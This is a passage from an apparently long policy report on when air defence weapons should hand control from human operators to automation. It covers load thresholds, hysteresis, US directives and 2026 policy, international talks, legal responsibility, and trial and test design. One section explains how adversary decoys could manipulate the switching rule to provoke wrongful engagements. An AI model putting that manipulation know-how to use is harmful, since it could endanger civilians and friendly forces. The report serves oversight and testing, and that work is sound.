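Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule, which they call Flip-Team, in 1,000 simulated three-second descents of a small drone. They used a second control formula with a preset p in place of a human.

| Strategy | Average cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
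| Single error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 percent lower than that of human control and 11 percent lower than that of machine control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 percent, which contradicts its table. The paper also attributes the single-threshold strategy's poor result partly to unnecessary switches, but that strategy switched only half as often as Flip-Team and probably did so at the wrong moments.

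Estimating p for a real operator is harder than the paper's method suggests. The method divides the number of overrides by the number of occasions on which the machine was in control and hadn't requested a handover. If the machine makes a mistake on one in 100 such occasions and the operator catches every mistake, the estimate is 1 percent, and the rule would treat her as unreliable. Designers should count only occasions when an override was warranted. They can create these in exercises by planting errors.

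### Why a single threshold makes a system flip

A load trigger with one threshold tends to switch control back and forth. If the operator is busy 82 percent of the time and the threshold is 80 percent, the machine takes some of her tracks. Her load then falls below 80 percent, so the machine gives them back, and she is at 82 percent again. Small errors in the load estimate can cause the same switching even when her actual load hasn't changed.

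Hysteresis prevents this by separating the two thresholds. In the run below, the system moves the identification of airliners from the approval tier to the veto tier when the operator is occupied 80 percent of the time, and moves it back only after that reading has stayed below 60 percent for a minute. The operator's load is 15 percentage points lower at the veto tier. The demand column shows her load with all her usual work, and the other columns show the reading and the resulting tier.

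| Time | Demand | Raise at 80%, lower below 60% for a minute | Single threshold at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 74% | 74%, approval | 74%, approval |
| 0:30 | 82% | 82%, veto | 82%, veto |
| 1:00 | 83% | 68%, veto | 68%, approval |
| 1:30 | 82% | 67%, veto | 82%, veto |
| 2:00 | 81% | 66%, veto | 66%, approval |
| 2:30 | 74% | 59%, veto | 74%, approval |
| 3:00 | 78% | 63%, veto | 78%, approval |
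| 3:30 | 73% | 58%, veto | 73%, approval |
| 4:00 | 71% | 56%, veto | 71%, approval |
| 4:30 | 70% | 55%, approval | 70%, approval |
| 5:00 | 70% | 70%, approval | 70%, approval |

The reading first drops below 60 percent at 2:30, but the rise to 63 percent restarts the one-minute count. The tier therefore changes twice in five minutes, compared with four times in a minute and a half under the single threshold. If the operator needs 30 seconds to take in two transfers, as in the earlier example, the four minutes at the veto tier save her 36 seconds of work. Under the single threshold, she saves 9 seconds of work but spends 60 seconds taking in the four transfers.

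A minimum time in a tier prevents brief switches even when the load really changes quickly. With these figures, the minimum is at least the break-even time of 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the drop in load from a transfer. If the machine took 25 points off the operator's load instead of 15, a load of 82 would drop to 57. After a minute at that level, the system would return the tracks to her and the cycle would start again. A wider gap would prevent this, or the system could decide when to return the tracks based on the load she would have after getting them back.

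Experiments have given mixed results on how much rapid switching harms performance. According to Inagaki, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Glenn and colleagues found no such loss in a flight management task. Both experiments used laboratory tasks, and an operator who must remember the history of a dozen tracks probably loses more with each switch.

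Stability makes the system slower to respond. In the run above, the machine keeps the airliners for two minutes after the load first drops below 60 percent, so the operator goes longer without following them. Veyrié and colleagues also require a high load to last for a set time before the assistant steps in, though this delay can be shorter than the one before it steps back. A 30-second delay before stepping in would leave the operator without help when she is busiest, and a missile at 300 m/s covers 9 km in that time. The tempo trigger should therefore bypass these delays for the single track that set it off. To prevent control of that track from switching back and forth, the machine can keep it until the engagement ends or the operator deliberately takes it back.

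### When triggers conflict

The hardest conflict to resolve occurs when the tempo is high but the gate is closed. A missile may leave the operator 2 seconds to respond while the orders still require her approval to fire. The gate should stay closed, because a gate that opens under enough pressure gives no protection when a mistake is most likely. Planners who want an exception for very fast, low-flying objects can write it into the gate's rules before the mission.

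The machine can still help below the cap. Inagaki describes "executive logic", in which automation completes every step up to a decision and leaves the final approval to a person. On the frigate, the machine could calculate the shot, point the launcher and put the evidence on one screen. It could also handle the airliners, which have their own gate. This might cut the operator's decision from 25 seconds to 10, but not to 2. Against the fastest missiles, the ship would then use its preset default and might be hit. If this conflict occurs often in exercises, the planners should reconsider the gate before the ship sails.

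Measures of load can also conflict. Suppose the ship has two load detectors with independent errors, each like the one in the earlier example, which caught 90 percent of overloaded minutes but was right in only a third of its alarms. A rule that reacts when either one fires catches 99 percent of overloaded minutes, but only about 21 percent of its alarms are right, so it suits an on-screen prompt. A rule that requires both to fire catches 81 percent, and 81 percent of its alarms are right, so it suits moving work to the machine.

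Averaging the measures would often hide the problem. For the Dutch crews who fell behind without rating their load any higher, that mismatch was the warning sign, but an average would have suggested moderate load.

Veyrié and colleagues switch modes based on the highest of their three scores, and bar the most active mode when the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or unreliable. This is cautious, but two of their written conditions conflict when the estimate is missing. One lets heavy traffic move the assistant from the manual mode to the middle one, and the other returns it to manual. If the conditions are followed literally, the assistant would keep switching between the two modes for as long as the sensor was not working. The paper also includes a safety policy that holds the assistant in one of those two modes, and applying it first would solve the problem.

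The operator may also disagree with the trigger and refuse to hand over control. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to, so her refusal is weak evidence that she is coping. For identifying airliners, the system could reasonably take over anyway and let her reclaim individual tracks, but her refusal should stand for firing.

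### Decoys that push up the tier

An enemy who knows or guesses the switching rule can try to manipulate it. Decoys that look like missiles can affect all the triggers at once, because they shorten the apparent time budget, add to the operator's load and raise the apparent share of hostile tracks.

Suppose the frigate has 95 harmless tracks and five missiles around it, and applies the equal-cost comparison to all of them together. Only 5 percent are hostile, so the operator keeps control. If the enemy adds ten decoys that the system counts as hostile, the share rises to almost 14 percent and control passes to the machine. The expected number of harmless tracks that the ship engages then rises from about one to about three. The machine also misses fewer of the real missiles, so the decoys would mainly suit an attacker who wants the ship to use up its interceptors or shoot down an airliner.

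A letter to the US defense secretary from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) raises the second possibility. It warns that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths, because the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in the country concerned after a single incident. The letter gives no example and doesn't discuss changes of tier. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already calls for systems that are robust to manipulation, but a weapon could pass a target-recognition test and still have a switching rule that decoys can exploit.

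The best protection is a cap on the machine's authority that sensor readings can't change. If the gate holds the decision to fire at the approval tier, a swarm of decoys can at most shift some identification work to the machine. Within the cap, the rule should make the comparison separately for each class of track, so that decoys low over the water don't change how the ship handles airliners at 10,000 metres. A transfer that permits firing should also require evidence from two kinds of sensor that are hard to fool in the same way, such as radar and infrared. Getting evidence from both takes longer and may not be possible against the fastest missiles.

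Designers can also limit what one transfer allows, for instance to four shots before a person has to renew it. The right number depends on the attack they expect, since a real raid of six missiles would exceed that limit. If the rule sets a minimum time in a tier, the crew should still always be able to lower the tier immediately. Otherwise a short burst of decoys could keep the ship in a higher tier for minutes after the crew had recognised them.

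## What current rules allow, and who may authorise a transfer

A limit on the machine's authority protects an airliner only if nobody can raise it casually. For US forces, most of the rules on who may raise that limit are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive specifies who approves a weapon's autonomous mode but gives no threshold for switching to it.

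### The 2023 directive

The Department of Defense's main requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to judge each shot. A captain could satisfy it by considering what is flying nearby before switching on an automatic gun.

The weapon's controls must show operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, report the system's status, and come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. This requirement covers functions that people switch on, but it doesn't address a machine that switches them on by itself, as it would under an automatic trigger based on cognitive load.

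The definition of an autonomous weapon probably covers that case. If a trigger can move firing from the approval tier to the veto tier, the weapon would count as autonomous even during periods when the trigger is not activated. A trigger that hands over only the identification of airliners would not make the weapon autonomous.

Weapons must also complete an engagement within the period and area that commanders and operators intended. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from an operator. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to ordering a transfer of control, and it returns control to a person.

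The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense policy told designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapon would not choose new targets by itself if its radio link failed. The 2023 version omits this explicit instruction, though a drone built to choose new targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous.

A weapon with an autonomous mode normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The requirement explicitly covers weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so a designer can't avoid the review by making the approval tier the default.

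The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. That change has no obvious effect, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### The exception for time-critical and saturation attacks

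One exception to the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed platform or staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. The exception depends on the tempo of the attack, but it sets no threshold in seconds or number of missiles.

The time budget suggests reading "time-critical" as an attack that leaves less time than one decision takes, and "saturating" as one where the decisions together take longer than the time available. On the frigate, a single missile at 900 m/s would be time-critical. A single missile at 300 m/s would not, but three at that speed arriving at once would saturate the operator. Nothing in the text prevents an official from taking "time-critical" to mean anything under two minutes, which could exempt a great many air defence weapons.

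The exception also determines only how much scrutiny the weapon gets before it enters service, not when a crew should switch modes. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review.

In 2012 the exception covered only crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version adds weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and for those it doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks. This seems backwards, because danger to a crew is a strong reason to accept some risk of an automatic mistake, while losing an uncrewed boat mainly means losing money and capability.

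The limit to materiel may also protect fewer people than it appears to, because the directive doesn't expressly exclude crewed aircraft, which are equipment with people inside.

### Who decides

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a weapon may have an autonomous mode | Three senior officials, unless an exception applies |
| Whether to waive their review in an urgent case | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
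| Whether to use an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exceptions | The senior officials; a combatant commander can't decide this alone |
| Which mode to use on a mission | Commanders, within the rules of engagement |
| When to activate or deactivate a function | Trained operators, following set procedures |

A gun that the Navy fielded to stop missiles therefore may not start selecting lorries on shore as targets, even if its operator is overloaded. But the directive doesn't assign the choice of mode to any rank. On an Aegis ship, the captain decides. After the 2003 accidents, the Air Force took over Patriot crews' authority to engage.

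Nobody in the table sets the threshold of an automatic trigger. An engineer might set a load threshold of 80 percent in the software years before an operator works under it. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order tests of each new operating state, and possibly of the whole system if there is a change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another. Lowering the load threshold from 80 to 60 percent might make the machine take over several times as often, but it arguably adds no new state and leaves the matrix unchanged.

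A new threshold might instead count as a change to the weapon's algorithms, which requires another senior review if the weapon now differs "substantially" from the approved version. The directive doesn't define that word either. It would be safer for the officials to approve the threshold as well, with a range within which a commander can adjust it.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of 4 December, it did not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

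The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires annual reviews of the directive. It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon at the veto tier can meet that definition, and one under full machine control perhaps can too, if correcting it after a bad shot is enough. The memorandum doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to act, and it doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It also provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

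A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the update compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, anticipates more autonomy but doesn't replace the directive. The Pentagon has not released the doctrine, but the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV quotes it as saying that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, and raise the tempo of operations. The force itself would choose much of that tempo, so it is a poor reason to raise a tier. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

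Suppliers have tried to limit the tier too. Anthropic, which provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon resisted such contractual limits and wanted access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the forces depend on. A supplier could therefore hardly enforce a cap, so the government would have to set and enforce it.

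Congress may write some limits on military AI into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Unlike the five-second rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, these provisions set no minimum time, so a stop button that works for only 2 seconds might comply.

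The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing data on how often air defence systems nearly fire at friendly aircraft. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft was a committee text in June, and Congress could still change or drop it.

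*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to be led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial capability. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if legislation doesn't pass. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly. Neither article reports that it will have the power to set tiers or thresholds, though whoever buys the weapons will influence both.

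The Pentagon is also speeding up approval of counter-drone weapons, which are likely candidates for the tempo exception. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a release that generally limits legal reviews to 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services must not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lowering the threshold for automatic fire ought to count as such a change, but the release doesn't mention thresholds. The policy does not change the rules on operational use.

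Even unchanged rules may not be followed closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which are guidance, not binding rules. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would notice that a threshold chosen in tests no longer suited conditions in the field. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

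### The dispute over "human control"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

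The difference between exercising judgement and having control matters most after a person has activated the weapon. A commander who sets a rule carefully and then loses contact with the weapon has exercised judgement and care, but it is much harder to argue that she still controls it.

American delegates argue that existing law requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap US forces against adversaries who ignore them, and that people remain accountable anyway. They add that the right amount of judgment varies. A counter-drone weapon under heavy attack may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city.

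That last point is sound, but it isn't a strong objection to a "context-appropriate" standard, which could allow automatic fire at a missile and still require a person's approval to attack a lorry. The weakness of the flexible US standard is that a force can formally comply with it even when targets arrive faster than people can check them. The Lieber Institute's article cites reports that Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10 percent. It recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control requirements for high-risk functions.

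The talks reached a decision point at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross also want binding rules.

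Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can stop them. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The states agreed to keep working on possible rules until 2028, with no guarantee that the result will bind anyone. Until then, limits on changes of tier will come mainly from national policy and the existing law of armed conflict.

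### Responsibility for a threshold set in advance

The law of armed conflict has no special rules for thresholds. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack. An officer who sets the range at which a gun will fire by itself arguably plans every attack that follows. That officer should therefore find out what else would trigger the gun and what civilian traffic to expect.

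How long the rule stays active also matters. Suppose the rule would wrongly match one airliner in 10,000, and 50 airliners pass each day (both figures are invented). Over one day, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 0.5 percent, which a commander might accept if intelligence points to an imminent missile attack. Over a 100-day deployment, the chance is 39 percent, so a decision to accept the one-day risk doesn't cover the whole deployment.

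The protocol also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Nobody can suspend a single shot with under 2 seconds' notice, but the crew can suspend the rule between shots, for instance when the IFF system fails. Someone has to watch for such changes as long as the rule is active.

Lawyers and governments disagree about whether approving the rule counts as human judgment over each attack. The US position suggests that it does. Commanders set the limits of the mission, legal advisers review the weapon beforehand, and operators monitor it and intervene when required. Against the 900 m/s missile, people can only exercise judgment in advance. A judgment made hours earlier may also be better than one made under fire. The frigate's commander can study flight schedules and consult a lawyer, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread a display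 under stress.

Opponents argue that the commander has judged a type of situation, while the law's tests apply to a specific attack and the people near it. The Tornado matched criteria that people had written in advance, and those criteria were wrong for an aircraft coming in to land.

The Pentagon's definitions partly support this view. Choosing a specific target group, such as a particular formation of tanks, counts as selecting a target, but choosing a general type of target, such as a model of tank, does not. A captain who approves automatic fire at fast, low objects has therefore not selected a target, which is why the gun counts as autonomous. The Pentagon can consistently maintain that the captain still exercised appropriate judgment, but the captain was judging which of the weapon's choices to accept.

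Whether a captain who approves fire in advance has judged an attack depends largely on what counts as one attack. If a raid of six missiles is a single attack, a captain who activates the rule when the radar detects the raid has judged that attack. It is hard to claim the same when the rule has been active for three weeks and the system fires at something nobody on board was thinking about. Advance approval is most convincing when the area, period and type of target are so narrow that the commander could have predicted nearly every shot.

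Blame may still fall on whoever had the last chance to object, as it did on the Patriot tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown. The American position spreads accountability across commanders, operators, and those who design or approve the weapon, which makes it easy for each to blame the others. A signed record of who set the threshold, on what evidence, and when it expires would make that harder.

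## The evidence needed to justify a threshold

An officer who approves a cognitive load threshold of 80 percent relies on five claims: people do worse beyond that point, the machine does better than they do there, the trigger detects the condition in time, the switch does no net harm, and people can take control back. Most experiments test one or two of these. If each claim independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 percent.

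### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People do worse beyond the threshold | Crews work by hand at several loads on both sides of it | Errors stay level, or rise well before the threshold |
| The machine does better there | Crews and machine get the same recorded tracks, some with faulty IFF | The machine's mistakes do as much harm as the crew's |
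| The trigger detects the condition in time | Testers compare its alarms with the moments when crews began to fall behind | Many misses or false alarms, or alarms too late to help |
| The switch does no net harm | Crews get the same amount of automation at triggered and at random times | Triggered switching does no better than random, or worse than none |
| People can take control back | Control returns without notice, sometimes after a planted machine error | Crews are too late, or accept the machine's wrong label |

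For a threshold in seconds, testers vary the time left for a decision instead of the load.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, recommend linking claims to tests in an "assurance case", which consists of the claims, the evidence, and an argument that the test evidence also holds for the system in service. They consider the argument the weakest part for the newest AI systems, and it is often weak for thresholds too. If 18 students fall behind at 80 percent in a simulator, the data may be sound, but somebody still has to explain why warfare officers at sea would fall behind at the same point.

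Testing a trigger needs a standard for overload that is independent of the trigger's own criterion. If a trigger fires when ten tracks are pending and the testers also define overload as ten pending tracks, the trigger will score perfectly whether or not the operator needs help. A better standard would be whether the operator identified a dangerous track too late or wrongly.

To test whether people can take back control, testers have to return it to the crew unexpectedly. Sometimes the machine should report that it can't identify a track, and sometimes it should give a wrong identification with high confidence. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A test that only measures how quickly the crew responds to an alarm wouldn't meet that requirement.

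Experienced crews won't necessarily pass the test. Richard and colleagues cite studies of remote supervision in which the time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of a good takeover, often better than experience. A crew can also fail for reasons unrelated to the threshold. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) treats a usable display and adequate training as conditions for effective control. Testers should therefore try a better display before concluding that people need a longer warning.

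### A sound trial

Suppose a navy wants to choose a load threshold for the frigate. It recruits 36 trained warfare officers, and each works through seven one-hour sessions in a simulator: one without automation, one with automation throughout, one with switching at random times, and one each with triggers at 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The order of sessions differs between officers so that practice and fatigue don't favour one condition. The 252 sessions take about 16 working days if four simulators each run four a day.

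In the random session, which is a yoked control, each officer gets the pattern of switches that another officer's load produced. This comparison makes little sense for a tempo trigger, because handing over a random track doesn't help against the missile. Testers should instead compare several ranges at which the ship takes over the track, and include a condition in which it never does.

The mix of tracks is harder to get right. In a month at sea, perhaps none of several thousand tracks is hostile. A trial with that mix would provide little data on missed threats, but a trial with a raid in every session would teach the officers to expect one. The navy could run some sessions with no hostile tracks, some with 5 percent hostile and some with 25 percent, without telling the officers which they will get. It should vary the total number of tracks separately, and include airliners off their usual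 route and friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

A sample of 36 officers is larger than most crew studies manage, but it isn't excessive. A trial needs about 34 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference half as large as the spread in individual officers' results. With eight people, the difference would have to be more than twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. A small navy that can't spare 36 warfare officers could run the trial with its allies, provided their officers train for the same tasks.

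For every track, the testers should record:

- what it really was, what label it got, and who or what assigned the label
- how much time remained when the decision came
- each transfer, the reading that caused it, and how long it lasted
- each override, and whether the machine had in fact made a mistake
- errors in the two minutes after each switch
- what the officer knew about the track when the testers stopped the simulation to ask.

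Workload ratings are also worth collecting, but they shouldn't decide the result, because the Dutch crews fell behind without rating their workload any higher. Average labelling accuracy isn't enough either, because it can improve while the number of airliners labelled hostile doubles. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of performance may not match performance in operations.

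The navy also has to guard against choosing a threshold that performed well only by chance. Suppose all four thresholds are equally good and chance moves each measured error rate by about 2 percentage points. The best of the four will look about 2 points better than their average. The navy should therefore choose the threshold with one group of officers and test it on another, after writing down what result would count as failure.

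### Rare errors

A trial like this can show which threshold reduces common mistakes. It can't show that a very harmful mistake is rare enough. Suppose a transfer counts as wrongful if the machine then labels a harmless aircraft hostile. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent transfers are all free of this error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, and for large n it is roughly

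upper bound = 3 ÷ n

| Independent transfers, none wrongful | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the navy therefore needs about 3,000 error-free transfers. If one goes wrong, it needs about 4,700 in total. Even a system that meets the requirement can fail this test. One with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 3,000 transfers without an error only 22 percent of the time. One with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 74 percent of the time.

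The experiments by de Greef, IJtsma, Prinzel, Rowan and their colleagues had between 8 and 40 participants each. Each person can go through many transfers, but repeated transfers by one person provide less evidence than the same number spread across different people. Eight officers with 40 error-free transfers each have 320 between them, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.9 percent if the transfers were independent. They aren't, because an officer who misunderstands the display once will probably misunderstand it again. If differences between officers account for a tenth of the variation in errors, the 320 transfers are equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and the bound rises to 4.6 percent. On the same assumptions, the navy would need roughly 370 officers with 40 transfers each to get the equivalent of 3,000 independent transfers.

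Ships at sea can gather data faster on mistakes that the machine makes by itself. In "shadow mode", the machine follows real traffic and records what it would have done, but has no authority to do it. The Dutch system, which works on every track all the time, could do this without much alteration. If 50 airliners pass a ship each day, it would need 600 days to record 30,000 passes, and ten ships would need 60 days. However, the same scheduled flights follow the same routes every day, so these passes aren't fully independent either. Shadow mode also can't test whether the machine misses missiles unless somebody attacks, and it can't test takeover because the operator never gives up control.

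### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply the raids and failures that shadow mode lacks. The Department of Defense manual calls for it when conditions are rare or dangerous. Officers can sit at real consoles while a computer simulates the missiles, so a navy can test takeover in the middle of a raid without risking a ship.

Software can also run thousands of simulated battles without people to find where the machine fails. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends programs that automatically vary the weather, sensor noise and the behaviour of objects. Other programs search for boundaries where a small change in the input produces a large change in the result. If the machine classifies an aircraft descending at 280 m/s as an aircraft but one descending at 290 m/s as a missile, testers can focus their live flights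 on descent rates in that range.

A simulator is built on assumptions about the threat, the equipment and the people. A million runs without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at 3 in a million, but that bound applies only to encounters like those simulated. Suppose 1 percent of real encounters involve something the programmers left out, such as an IFF set without the right codes, and the machine makes a wrongful identification in a tenth of those. Those errors alone would produce an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and more runs of the same simulator would not reveal them.

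Simulated people are the weakest part of a simulation. A control formula, such as the one Banik and Hovakimyan used in place of a person, can't reproduce human errors and reactions such as losing track of an airliner or resenting an interruption. Testers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with the results of real crews' exercises, but accuracy on quiet watches is weak evidence that it will be accurate during a raid. According to the guidebook, some adversary actions are also hard to simulate fully.

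### Showing the uncertainty

A report that only recommends a threshold of "80 percent" leaves out most of what a commander needs to know. It should show the results at every threshold, and how the best choice depends on the share of tracks that are hostile and on the relative harm of missing a threat and labelling a harmless track hostile. The rates below are invented. The last four columns give the harm per 1,000 tracks, expressed as an equivalent number of missed threats. In the columns marked "× 10", labelling a harmless track hostile counts as ten times as harmful as missing a threat.

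| Threshold | Threats missed | Harmless tracks labelled hostile | 10% hostile, equal costs | 10% hostile, × 10 | 30% hostile, equal costs | 30% hostile, × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 2.4% | 26 | 220 | 29 | 180 |
| 70% | 6% | 1.8% | 22 | 168 | 31 | 144 |
| 80% | 9% | 1.4% | 22 | 135 | 37 | 125 |
| 90% | 14% | 1.2% | 25 | 122 | 50 | 126 |
| Never transfer | 20% | 1.0% | 29 | 110 | 67 | 130 |

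When 10 percent of tracks are hostile and both kinds of error count equally, thresholds of 70 and 80 percent are about equally good. If a wrong "hostile" label counts ten times as heavily, never transferring control is best. When 30 percent of tracks are hostile and both errors count equally, 60 percent is best. In the last column, the options from 80 percent upwards are so close that a trial of 36 officers would hardly show a difference, so the navy could choose among them on other grounds, such as how often the system interrupts the crew.

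The report can also give the ratio at which the best option changes. If 10 percent of contacts are hostile, never transferring control becomes the best option once a wrong "hostile" label counts more than about 3.3 times as heavily as a missed threat. A commander may not know whether the right ratio is 5 or 20, but can probably say whether it is above 3.3 in a strait with heavy airliner traffic.

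Differences between operators need the same treatment. Suppose 12 officers are tested, and the level at which they start making more mistakes averages 78 percent occupied, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A threshold of 78 percent would come too late for about half of such officers. Helping 95 percent of them in time would require a threshold of about 65 percent, but the machine would then take work from many who were coping well. Twelve people are also too few to measure the spread precisely. The standard deviation could plausibly be from 6 to 14 points, which would put the safer threshold between 56 and 69 percent.

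The same officer can vary from day to day as much as two officers differ from each other. A tired officer may leave the machine in control for longer than an alert officer would, as in the model by Banik and Hovakimyan. A trial that tested only rested officers in the morning would miss this, so some sessions should take place at the end of a night watch.

### What testing guidance requires of a handover

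Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that military testing has traditionally focused on the performance and reliability of the technology but not on how it works with its operators.

Under the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, testers should establish testable requirements for authority and "handoff protocols", and check that performance holds up when operators are stressed, busy or tired. The guidebook sets no pass marks for either, and doesn't appear to specify how many seconds a takeover may take. It also states that the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature, and that reaction time and accuracy may not be enough.

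The guidebook recommends different tests for different roles. At the approval tier, testers should check whether the display lets a person make an informed decision. At the veto tier, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts a person who can respond effectively. Under full machine control, they should check whether the system stays within the commander's intent. A frigate that moves between tiers needs all of these tests and another for the transitions. To test the transitions, the guidebook suggests a form of hazard analysis that can reveal ambiguous changes of control, like the one that brought down the F/A-18 in 2003.

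Some systems that have tiers, in this report's sense, fall outside the guidance. The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't act physically and the automation of tasks on human-operated systems. A command system that labels tracks for a frigate's crew could fit either description. The Pentagon's 2024 manual has no such exclusion, but it doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon plans to extend the manual to these technologies when test procedures for them mature.

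That gap matters for agentic AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and often keep a memory of earlier work. Most run on generative models. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced the programme.

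Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out whether testers could keep such a promise. They identify eight assumptions behind established methods, all of which agentic systems weaken. Two examples are that a system repeats its behaviour and that tests of a single part are still a reliable guide to how it behaves once connected to the others. Even a simple rerun can mislead, because the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Testers therefore have to repeat each scenario many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

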